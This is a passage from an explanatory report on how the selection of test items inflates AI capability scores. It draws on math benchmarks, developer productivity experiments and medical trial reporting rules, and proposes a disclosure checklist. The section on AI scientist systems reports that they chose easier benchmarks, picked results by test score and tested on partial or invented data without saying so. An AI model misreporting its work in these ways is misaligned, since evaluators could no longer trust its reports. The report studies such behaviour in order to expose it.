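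Bloom's choices lower the rate too. The 68 conjectures are about a tenth of the open Erdős problems, and many of the rest are obscure questions that few people have tried to answer. Astra would probably have scored above 3% on the full set of 652. The DeepMind runs covered many of these easier problems and had rates of only 0.6% and 2.5%, but they used earlier models and different budgets, so the table can't isolate the effect of problem choice.

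A less visible filter is that FrontierMath Erdős included only problems still open in August, which removed everything AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of similar calibre. Two of those he singles out, numbers 146 and 183, were among the ten results OpenAI had announced for the internal version of Astra. Counting them would give Astra 4 out of 70, or 6%, although it solved them under different conditions. This resembles building a benchmark from questions that earlier models failed, except that here a problem was excluded if any person or model had solved it.

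With so few successes, chance also matters. Two successes in 68 problems are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model with a true rate of 3% would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight. The range is probably wider than this because the problems are related. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all the pairwise sums are different), so a single insight might solve several.

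The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. Epoch AI's repeat attempts are much stronger evidence, because Astra solved its two problems again in all eight attempts, each time for less than $300, whereas the other models had failed both problems.

The repeat attempts also show how misleading a list of successes can be. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra eventually solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The cheapest solution to each cost between $47 and $617, so a company could truthfully announce that it had solved five significant open problems for less than $1,600 in total. But the whole effort cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved, and included 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts on 56 other conjectures.

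Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's October release. This 25% isn't an updated score for any model, because it counts everyone's successes, with any number of attempts and any budget. Epoch AI therefore lists outside solutions separately from its benchmark results.

### What a single proof establishes

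Failures on other problems don't make a proof less valid. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample was discovered with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check it by calculation, so the existence claim stands even if Claude failed on many other problems that month.

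OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is a similar case. It announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. We know only partly how many problems were tried. OpenAI says it ran its agents on all the open Millennium problems "and a few other high-impact problems" (quoted in Willison 2026). Six Millennium problems were open at the time, so the September success rate for that group was at most one in six. TechSpot puts the project's cost in the millions of dollars. Neither the success rate nor the cost affects whether the equations can break down.

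A doctoral student choosing a thesis problem may want to know how likely an AI system is to solve it first. A university deciding whether to buy computing time may want to know what a typical solution costs, including failed attempts. Neither can learn this from a list of famous theorems that AI has proved. Such a list does rule out low estimates of AI's best performance, and Tao's complaint about reporting bias doesn't support such estimates.

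An existence claim still requires a genuine success, which is harder to ensure as the number of attempts grows. Suppose 1% of failed attempts end in a wrong proof that looks right. Among 4,000 problems there would be about 36 such proofs, roughly a tenth of the 372 results OpenAI announced. Lean protects very well against this, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate within days of the release. By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

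A correct proof can also turn out to be old. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by an AI. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem in a 1977 paper. Searching long lists of neglected problems makes such mistakes more likely, because people may have forgotten the solutions as well as the problems. The pair succeeded with a different problem less than two weeks later.

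### Tasks that developers kept out of an experiment

When people hide failures, AI looks better than it is. In an experiment on programmers, people's choices probably made AI look worse.

METR (2026) wanted to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. Its first study, with data from February to June 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). A second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, all working on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task before starting it. METR then randomly assigned the task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

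For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers could decide which tasks to submit. When surveyed, 30 to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers refused to join because they would have had to do about half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without it.

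As in the enriched drug trials, random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the cases that were selected. The tasks that developers submitted exclude many on which AI would have helped most, which is the reverse of predictive enrichment. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four fifths of a developer's tasks and 90% on the remaining fifth. If the developer holds back that fifth, the experiment will find a saving of 10%, although the average across all tasks is 26%.

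After the random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI's advantage would look too small. METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks and developers.

The survey figure means that 30 to 50% of developers held back some tasks, not that 30 to 50% of the tasks are missing. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The held-back tasks are also ones on which developers expected AI to help a lot, and METR has found that developers' estimates of their own speedups can be quite unreliable.

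TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to test whether developers' expectations of how much time AI would save predicted the actual savings. Before each assignment, developers had estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. Where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the actual saving was about 12%, compared with 5% on other tasks and 6% overall. So their expectations seem to have been informative, though much too optimistic. The real difference may be smaller, since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger gap.

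If the missing tasks were like the ones with a 12% saving and made up half of all tasks, the overall saving would rise only from 6% to 9%. TFD also gives a deliberately generous estimate of 20%, which assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest estimated gain. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess, and no calculation on the submitted tasks can show what happened on the missing ones.

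METR calls its estimates a likely lower bound. Some developers had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which could distort the result in either direction. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. If the code written with AI was worse, the time saved would overstate the benefit.

The figures of 19% slower and 18% faster come from different groups of developers, who submitted different kinds of tasks for different pay, so the change between them is not a reliable measure of AI's progress over the year. METR believes, based partly on conversations with developers, that they gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

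METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter experiments at higher pay, so that developers have less reason to hold tasks back, or assign everyone the same tasks. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI on all their tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more enthusiasts would refuse to take part.

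### AI systems that choose their own benchmarks

AI systems now make some of these choices themselves. An "AI scientist" system proposes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper, so it may also choose which benchmarks to test the idea on. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make that choice.

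Luo and colleagues invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They made 20 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty by complicating the rule, adding symbols or lengthening the sequences. They gave each benchmark a meaningless five-letter name and shuffled the list before each run. The systems saw only the names and a "best previous score" for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. Luo and colleagues asked each system to pick four benchmarks and repeated this 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times without the previous scores.

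The AI Scientist v2 explicitly named its benchmarks in about a third of the runs. When it could see the previous scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When it couldn't, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random. A method that scores 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on the five levels, from easiest to hardest, would average about 77% on the benchmarks chosen with the scores visible and 69% on those chosen without them.

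Choosing benchmarks with high previous scores doesn't show that the system was trying to make its own method look good. Such scores suggest an easy benchmark, but they are also harder to beat, so a system aiming for a new record should have chosen benchmarks with low scores. Luo and colleagues found no tendency for systems to pick benchmarks on which their own methods did well. A reader who sees only the final average would still be misled.

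Agent Laboratory usually chose the first benchmarks listed, regardless of difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs in which it chose benchmarks, it picked the first four on the list, and hiding the previous scores barely changed this (79.6%). Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,845 tries. This did no harm in the experiment because the list was in random order, but real lists often start with the oldest or most popular benchmarks, and models may do unusually well on those.

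Both systems' choice of which results to report was more clearly flawed. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, ranked by their results on the training and validation data (used to build and tune a method). They then swapped the scores on the test data, which should play no part in the choice, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A system that selects this way will tend to report test scores inflated by luck, as happens when someone reports the best score from several models.

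The systems also sometimes tested a method on part of a dataset, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues used another AI model to look for four kinds of fault, including poor benchmark choice and selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished papers, which is no better than chance. When it also had the systems' logs and code, it was right 74% of the time but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers.

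These 2025 systems ran on older models, and newer ones may choose better. Their logs did record the options they had passed over, which was an advantage over the mathematicians and programmers.

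## What a report should disclose about selection

People who select test items rarely keep logs like the AI scientist systems do, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from the selection. Medical journals have the same problem with run-in periods. Their reporting rules are a good starting point for AI, although researchers often don't follow them.

### What doctors needed to know in 1998

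Pablos-Méndez and colleagues ended their 1998 paper on run-ins by advising medical journal editors that every report of a trial with a run-in should state the type of run-in, the share of patients it excluded and the reasons. The type shows which patients the run-in favoured, and so which way it probably biased the result. The share limits how large the distortion can be. The reasons show whether the exclusions had much to do with the outcome, since patients who moved to another city are probably more like the remaining patients than those who fell ill on the drug are.

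A report should disclose how inputs were selected in the abstract as well as the methods section. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, notes that some readers use the abstract to decide whether to read the article, and that others can't access the full text. For an AI capability claim, the equivalent of the abstract is the launch announcement, which many more people read than the technical appendix.

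Pablos-Méndez and colleagues also wanted the discussion section to explain what the run-in meant for doctors treating ordinary patients. The report of the tacrine trial shows why this is a separate requirement. Its abstract and discussion clearly described the design, but its interpretation didn't specifically address how to apply the results in practice. A doctor could learn that the investigators had randomized only a third of the patients and still not know how much benefit to expect for the next patient.

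The advice was also that people who combine results from several trials should explain how they allowed for run-ins. A close parallel in AI is an index that averages a model's scores on many benchmarks. If some of those benchmarks dropped questions that models found easy and others dropped questions that were hard to grade, the average doesn't measure performance on any clear set of tasks.

### The flow diagram

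Pablos-Méndez and colleagues wanted run-ins added to the standard checklist for reporting trials. The best-known such checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996 and which many medical journals endorse. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items and a diagram.

The diagram shows the patients' progress through the trial from top to bottom. The first box gives the number of people the investigators assessed, and a box beside it gives the number they excluded before randomization, with reasons. The diagram then splits into one column for each treatment group. Each column shows how many patients received the treatment, how many dropped out and how many the investigators analyzed. A reader can subtract the exclusions at each stage to check whether anyone is missing.

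CONSORT is strictest about patients lost after randomization. Investigators must report these losses for each group and give a fuller explanation than "protocol deviation". The rules for exclusions before randomization are looser, since investigators must state their eligibility criteria but need to give the number of people assessed only "if available". The explanatory guide calls this number arguably less important than the others because it affects only how widely the result applies. None of CONSORT's 30 items mentions run-in periods.

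These priorities make sense for a drug trial, where losing more participants from one group than another can bias the comparison between them. But a benchmark score often involves no comparison between groups, and most of its selection happens before the test, where CONSORT requires the least reporting. AI testers who followed CONSORT unchanged could leave out much of what their readers need.

*Checklist for the preparation and review of pain clinical trial publications*, a supplement to CONSORT, suits AI better than CONSORT alone. It recommends reporting how many people the investigators screened before randomization and why they excluded some. In its example, 650 patients start and 200 don't meet the entry criteria. Another 30 leave after a baseline week, 18 because their pain was too mild, 7 because they filled in too few diary entries and 5 because they didn't come back. These counts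 take only a few lines, and they show that the baseline week removed few people.

### Rules for medical AI

CONSORT-AI is an extension of CONSORT for trials of AI systems. Its 14 additional items appear in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. One requires "inclusion and exclusion criteria at the level of the input data", separately from the criteria for patients. For instance, a patient may be eligible for a trial but have a CT scan that is too poor for the AI system to use. Investigators should report this as an exclusion and specify who judged the quality, when and how. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that this information helps evaluators distinguish AI that works only in ideal conditions from AI suitable for real-world settings.

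Under another item, investigators should report how much data was poor or missing, how they handled it and how it affected patients' care. For the eye-screening system in Thailand, this would mean reporting the share of images that the system rejected and what happened to the affected patients. In the vote on the item's first wording, 77% of the experts supported it, short of the required 80%, but 97% approved a revised version.

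STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, which are closer to benchmarks than drug trials are. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and 36 co-authors (2025) consulted more than 240 people in developing it (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Several of its requirements would transfer to AI benchmarks with little change. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the source of the data, whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and how severe the disease was in those who had it. Knowing the severity helps readers spot the spectrum effect.

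Researchers must list their criteria for both participants and data "in the order that they are applied". The order matters because one case can fail several criteria. If a scan is blurred and the patient is also too young for the study, the exclusion is counted under whichever criterion was applied first. *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol of a study that follows the guideline, lists this requirement as one of only four older STARD items that the guideline's developers revised for AI.

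STARD-AI also requires researchers to report whether the distribution of disease in their data matches what they would expect among the intended users' patients. Few AI announcements include a comparable statement about their test items. But STARD-AI has no item specifically about screening inputs with an AI model and keeping those the model gets right, the filter most likely to inflate a score.

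### How often researchers comply

In *Randomized clinical trials with run-in periods* (2019), Laursen, Paludan-Müller and Hróbjartsson took a random sample of 470 trials from 2014 and found that 25 reported a run-in. They counted the reporting as complete if it gave the number of patients who entered the run-in, the number excluded, the reasons, and the characteristics of the excluded patients. Only two of the 25 met this standard, and in both the run-in had excluded nobody.

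Describing the excluded patients is demanding, and 22 of the 25 trials didn't do it. But 12 didn't even report how many patients they had excluded, and 18 didn't report the reasons, so at most seven could have met the simpler standard that Pablos-Méndez and colleagues had proposed 16 years earlier. Laursen and colleagues also found that, for two of the 12 trials with several publications, at least one publication didn't mention the run-in at all.

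They suggested that the next version of CONSORT should cover run-ins, perhaps as an extra stage in the flow diagram between screening and randomization. That version, published in 2025, still has no item on run-ins.

Leading journals seem to do somewhat better. Collister and colleagues called the reporting of run-ins "heterogeneous" in the 42 trials they found, and one trial didn't report what patients took during the run-in. But about two thirds of the trials included the run-in in their flow diagram. That figure comes from Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2025), *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, which examined 34 run-ins that admitted only patients who took their medication. All these trials measured adherence, but none published the measurements. Only 15 reported how many patients the run-in had excluded. Those 15 run-ins excluded 29% of patients, and there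 were no data on how many of the excluded patients had failed the adherence test.

In eight of the 34, the investigators combined a numerical threshold with their own discretion. Nobody else can reproduce such a filter from its description, and the same applies when benchmark builders drop questions they consider unsuitable. The thresholds were also noisy, since half of the run-ins lasted two weeks or less. A patient who takes 90% of daily doses on average, missing days at random, would fall below an 80% threshold in about one two-week run-in out of six. To judge this noise, readers need to know how long the run-in lasted or, for a benchmark, how many screening runs were used.

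A rule about run-ins might have helped. A review of 50 evaluations of how well trial reports follow CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials, found more complete reporting of 25 of the 27 CONSORT items in journals that endorsed the checklist. This doesn't prove that the checklist was the cause, as the *CONSORT 2025 statement* acknowledges, because careful journals may be more likely to endorse it. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that a checklist probably does some good.

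A written protocol doesn't stop researchers from changing their filters. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 52 trial protocols with the 75 publications that followed. The eligibility criteria differed from the protocol in 85% of the publications, and 41% contained new criteria. Many of these changes may have been innocent, but someone who read only the final article couldn't know about them. A report should therefore include the date when the testers finalized each selection rule.

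### What AI reporting standards cover

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a reporting framework for AI evaluations from the recommendations in 52 papers. Its topics include "task types & item development", "splits & holdouts" and "contamination, gaming & awareness". A benchmark builder could describe a filter under item development, but no topic heading refers to excluded items or the size of the original pool. They also compared 15 earlier instruments and classed none as a full framework for reporting evaluations. They classed eight, including the 2025 standard STREAM, as partial or indirect frameworks.

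Evaluation Cards help with one kind of hidden selection by tracing every score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" can find out that the test was MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. But readers also need to know how those 500 problems were chosen.

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For the typical benchmark, public documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields. Some fields may be blank because the system missed the information, since it relies on a language model to extract much of it from papers and websites. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. And 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second report to check.

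Reuel and colleagues collect information automatically because, they argue, manual checklists are tiring to fill in, make teams repeat each other's work and have rarely caught on. They therefore include mainly information likely to appear in published material, and leave decisions made along the way, such as pilot runs, to preregistrations and other records.

Software can't extract the number of discarded items from a paper that doesn't report it, and the published dataset contains only the items that passed the filter. The people who apply the filter have to record the numbers when they apply it.

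### A checklist for AI claims

The checklist below is a proposal that adapts the medical rules to AI. Its second column shows which parts have a precedent.

| What to report | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| The pool, with its size, source and dates | STARD-AI, on the source of the data |
| Each filter in order, with the reason and the number of items it removed | STARD-AI, on the order of criteria, and the CONSORT flow diagram |
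| Who applied each filter, when they fixed the rule and whether they had seen any model's results | CONSORT-AI, on when, how and by whom. The part about model results adapts a STARD-AI rule on what assessors knew |
| Any model used for screening, with its version and the number of runs | New, although CONSORT-AI requires the version of the system in the trial |
| The score before and after each filter, or "not tested" | New |
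| A headline claim worded for the kept items, with the retention rate | The 1998 advice on abstracts. The rule on wording is new |

The software company could report an item flow like the one in the next table, which is the equivalent of a trial's flow diagram. Suppose the company set its first two rules before running any model, then screened the remaining reports with an early version of its system. Later it ran the finished system on all 1,000 reports, and an engineer judged the repairs that a program couldn't check.

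| Step | Who applied the filter | Had they seen model results? | Reports removed | Reports left | Finished system's score on those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' fault reports from the past year | – | – | – | 1,000 | 50% |
| Remove reports too vague to reproduce | Support staff | No | 250 | 750 | 60% |
| Remove faults whose repair a program can't check | Test engineers | No | 150 | 600 | 65% |
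| Remove faults that the early version failed to fix in one run | A script | Yes, the filter uses them | 200 | 400 | 80% |

Together, the three filters raised the score by 30 points. The last filter accounts for half of that increase, although it removed the second-fewest reports. If a company disclosed only its retention rate of 0.4, readers could not tell this harmful filter from the two more defensible ones.

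The table also makes the result useful to more customers. A customer whose staff already send back vague reports can use the 60% in the second row as a starting estimate, while one who would forward every report should expect something closer to 50%. Few customers could use the 80%, because applying the last filter requires a copy of the early version.

An honest headline would read "The system fixed 80% of 400 clear, machine-checkable faults that an earlier version had already fixed, and 50% of all 1,000 reported faults." If that is too long for an announcement, the company can give the 50% figure alone, but the 80% figure is misleading without its conditions.

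Companies often won't have tested the excluded items, in which case they can write "not tested" in the last column. The counts are still enough to work out the range of 32% to 92% for the whole pool. Some of the missing scores are easy to get. A program can already check repairs for the 200 reports that the early version failed, so the company only needs to run its finished system on them. In this example it would fix 70, which narrows the range to between 39% and 79%.

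Anything testers remove after the final test needs its own row, because by then they know how the removal will affect the score. This includes tasks they find to be flawed when they review the failures, and runs they discard because the model cheated or crashed. CONSORT-AI similarly counts unusable input data as exclusions from the analysis rather than from enrolment if a trial collects the data after randomization.

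OpenAI's 2024 report on SWE-bench Verified shows that much of this disclosure is practical. It included the counts, the rules and GPT-4o's scores on the original and filtered benchmarks. But its counts start from SWE-bench, which was already a filtered set of bugs. A company could abuse the choice of starting pool by counting only what remained after its most helpful filter. The best protection is to name a source that outsiders can count, such as every bug report in a public tracker between two dates.

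### Secrecy, danger, cost and lost records

Some developers keep their test questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. They can still publish an item flow, since it contains counts and rules but no questions, much as a clinical trial's flow diagram doesn't identify patients. Readers couldn't check the counts themselves, but an outside auditor with access to the pool could. If describing a filter would reveal too much about the questions, the developer can make the description vaguer and still give the counts.

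Disclosure is harder for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a test covers the steps needed to make a biological weapon, and the model solved most of the tasks for one step and none for another. Publishing the item flow would show an attacker where the model could help. The testers could publish only the totals and give the breakdown to a government institute. They should still say publicly whether they chose the tasks that looked most feasible or the ones that earlier models had failed, because a low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability if the tasks looked feasible.

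One reasonable objection to long checklists is the work they require. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* names the length of STARD-AI, which has 40 items, as a possible barrier to its use. The checklist proposed here has six, and if the filters are written in code, a few extra lines can print the number of items before and after each filter. Only the scores on excluded items are expensive. In FrontierMath Erdős, for example, giving a model one attempt at each of the 584 open conjectures that Bloom didn't choose could cost up to $175,000, so "Not tested" would be an acceptable entry.

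A bigger difficulty may be getting companies to disclose unflattering numbers. A medical journal can refuse to publish a trial without a flow diagram, but AI companies publish their own announcements. Reuel and colleagues found that when developers and outside testers had both reported results, the outside testers disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers disclosed 0.0%. Voluntary disclosure is therefore probably not enough. Leaderboards could refuse results without an item flow, and large customers could demand one before they buy.

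Sometimes the numbers no longer exist. A mathematician who has tried an AI system on dozens of problems over a year may have no list of the failures, and the builders of an old benchmark may have deleted the items they rejected. They should write "unknown" instead of leaving the pool out, so that readers know nobody can calculate a success rate for it. CONSORT allows for the fact that investigators don't always know how many people they assessed. Other records, such as an early draft of the paper or the change history of the code that built the dataset, may supply some of the missing numbers. For new work, a simple log of every problem tried, started before the first attempt, would prevent this loss.

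## Estimating performance beyond the selected items

Even if the software company has a complete record of its filters, it may have to write "not tested" beside the items it excluded. It can estimate the missing score in several ways, but the ones that take less work usually require stronger assumptions about how the excluded items compare with the kept ones.

### Testing a random sample of the exclusions

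The most dependable method is to test some of the excluded items. Suppose the company has no results on its 600 excluded fault reports. It draws 100 of them at random, runs its system with the same prompt and tools as before, and finds that the system fixes 15. The estimate for the whole pool is the usual weighted average:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15% = 32% + 9% = 41%

The company tested all 400 kept reports, so only the 15% has a sampling error. The standard error of 15 successes in 100 is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100), or 3.57 percentage points. The excluded reports make up 60% of the pool, so the standard error of the pool estimate is 0.6 × 3.57 = 2.1 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 4 points either way. Without the sample, the company could say only that the pool's rate was between 32% and 92%. Even 25 sampled reports would have given a margin of 8 or 9 points.

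The sample has to be random, because an engineer who picks 100 "typical" exclusions adds another filter. Someone also has to grade the repairs, and the difficulty of doing so may be why the company excluded these reports. If engineers can't decide whether 10 of the 100 repairs worked, the number fixed could be anywhere from 15 to 25. The pool estimate could then be anywhere from 41% to 47% before sampling error, which is still far better than no estimate.

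The 4-point margin applies to these 1,000 reports. For next year's reports it should be about 5 points, because the 1,000 are only a sample of what customers might send. It should be wider if many reports concern the same component, since the system may fix all of those or none. *SOTA or Luck?* suggests checking for this problem by resampling whole groups of tasks, such as everything from one software project, instead of single tasks. If the margin grows a lot, the test contains less independent evidence than its number of tasks suggests.

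### Excluded items with no valid answer

Testers can also use the same sample to estimate how many exclusions were justified. Some items have no valid answer, such as a report whose text the company's database has garbled beyond recovery. Testers should remove these items from the denominator because they belong to no target population. If 17 of the 100 sampled exclusions have no valid answer, the excluded part of the pool contains about 498 valid reports instead of 600. The system would still fix about 90 of them, so the pool rate becomes (320 + 90) / 898, or 46%.

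Testers have to keep reports that are merely hard, ambiguous or expensive to grade, because customers will go on sending them. A good engineer might respond to an ambiguous report by looking through the code or asking the customer a question, and testers can give the system credit for doing the same. They can test fewer of the reports that are expensive to grade and pay someone to judge the results.

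It is reasonable to count a task as real work if a competent person who had the same information, and could ask questions, could produce something the customer would accept. By this standard, many of the "impossible" tasks in SWE-bench were real work with a bad test, such as the one whose test required a warning that no one could have guessed. When testers have the resources, they should fix the grading of such a task and keep the task.

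### Reweighting by difficulty or type

If testers can't run the system on the excluded items, they can at least use post-stratification to correct for how the filter changed the mix of items. They sort the pool into groups, find the system's score on the kept items in each group, and average the scores, weighting each by its group's share of the pool.

The table below sorts the company's reports by how long the repair would take a developer. The last column gives the results the company would get if it tested all 600 excluded reports. It doesn't have these results when it reweights.

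| Repair time | Reports in pool | Reports kept | Fixed among kept | Fixed among excluded (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 300 | 220 | 90% | 40% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 400 | 140 | 75% | 15% |
| Over an hour | 300 | 40 | 42.5% | 7% |
| All reports | 1,000 | 400 | 80% | 15% |

The reweighted score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% + 0.3 × 42.5%, or about 70%. This is closer than 80% to the true rate of 41%, but still 29 points too high. Reweighting assumes that kept and excluded reports in the same band are equally easy for the system. In the middle band, it treats the 260 excluded reports as if the system would fix 75% of them, when it would fix only 15%. The ordinary margin of error for the 70%, about 6 points, does not account for this error.

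If the filter removed vague reports, the company would need to group reports by how clear they are, so narrower time bands wouldn't help much. Human difficulty ratings may also be a poor basis for the groups. NIST compared 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

A better basis for the estimate is how AI systems scored on every item before filtering. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented characters, then drop any rewrite that had lost information needed for the answer. The remaining questions therefore differed between characters. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original questions into ten groups by the tested models' average scores, then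 reweighted the remaining questions so that each group counted for its original share. They say the losses were uneven partly because some writing styles are harder to imitate than others, which their correction doesn't cover.

Reweighting can't help with a type of item that the filter removed completely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports describe faults that appear only on customers' own hardware, and the company excluded every one, so it has no score for them to weight. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) gives the same warning about medical prediction models, where weighting can't recover kinds of patients who are absent from the data. The company can limit its claim to the other 900 reports, or it can let the missing score range from 0% to 100%, which makes its estimate for the whole pool a range 10 percentage points wide.

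Testers can also weight the score for each type of task by how often that type comes up in real use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing such a score for a few common settings, since many benchmarks count every task equally. This requires separate scores for each type and data on what users ask for, which outside testers often don't have. As before, it also assumes that the tested items of each type are a fair sample of that type.

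### Using known chances of selection

Weighting is much safer if the testers know each item's chance of selection because they set it themselves. Each tested item then counts for 1 divided by that chance. The company tested every kept report, so each counts once. It tested one in six of the excluded reports, so each of those counts six times:

(320 × 1 + 15 × 6) / 1,000 = 41%

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic when only some patients get a definitive test. Suppose 1,000 people take a new blood test. All 200 who test positive get a biopsy, and 160 have the disease. Of the 800 who test negative, doctors choose 80 at random for a biopsy and find four with the disease. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the blood test caught 160 of 164 cases, or 98%. But only one in ten of the people who tested negative had a biopsy, so the four missed cases represent about 40, and the better estimate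 is 160 of 200, or 80%.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) stresses that such corrections depend on knowing why some patients went unverified. If the doctors had instead chosen the 80 patients who looked most ill, counting each missed case ten times would be wrong. An AI company that dropped reports "at the engineers' discretion" has the same problem, because nobody knows how likely each report was to be dropped.

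Testers can deliberately favour hard items if they know each item's chance of being selected. They might test half of the items they expect to be hard and a tenth of the rest, then count each hard item twice and each of the others ten times. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared selection rules on 17 models that classify computer code. Rules from statistical sampling gave more robust accuracy estimates and didn't systematically find fewer failures.

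### Predicting a full score from a few items

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the full score from a small part of it. Many of their methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and it models the chance of success as:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here α describes how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. If α is 1, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and a 12% chance of getting an item of difficulty 3 right. Researchers first estimate the items' difficulties from other systems' results. They can then estimate a new system's ability from a few items and predict how it would do on all the others.

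In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) extended this model to several abilities and chose each new item based on a system's answers so far. After 16 items, they could predict the system's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of just under 7 points. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for those too.

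The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how the testers choose the items. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tried 15 rules for choosing a fifth of a benchmark's tasks, and used an agent's score on those tasks to estimate its score on all of them. The table gives the median error, in percentage points, for four of these rules on two programming benchmarks.

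| How the rule chooses tasks | SWE-bench Verified | USACO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| From each category of task in turn | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Tasks that about half of the other agents solve | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| Tasks that a language model rates hardest on several factors | 25.8 | 29.3 |

The last rule is a form of enrichment. It is useful for finding failures, but the success rate on the tasks it picks is a poor estimate of the rate on the whole benchmark. The category rule is meant to cover every kind of task, and it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks in the study. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate 0.8 points away from the full-benchmark score. But its result on USACO shows that it can also be very inaccurate, so random selection is safer for someone who can't check the estimate.

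An uneven selection of questions does no harm if testers correct for it afterwards. When Kipnis and colleagues built their short benchmark, they removed questions that models answered correctly more than 95% of the time, much as adversarial filtering does. They then used thousands of models' answers to the original questions to fit a formula that estimates a model's full score on each original benchmark from its results on the remaining questions, with a typical error of 1.2 points. Builders of filtered benchmarks usually report the score on the remaining questions without converting it.

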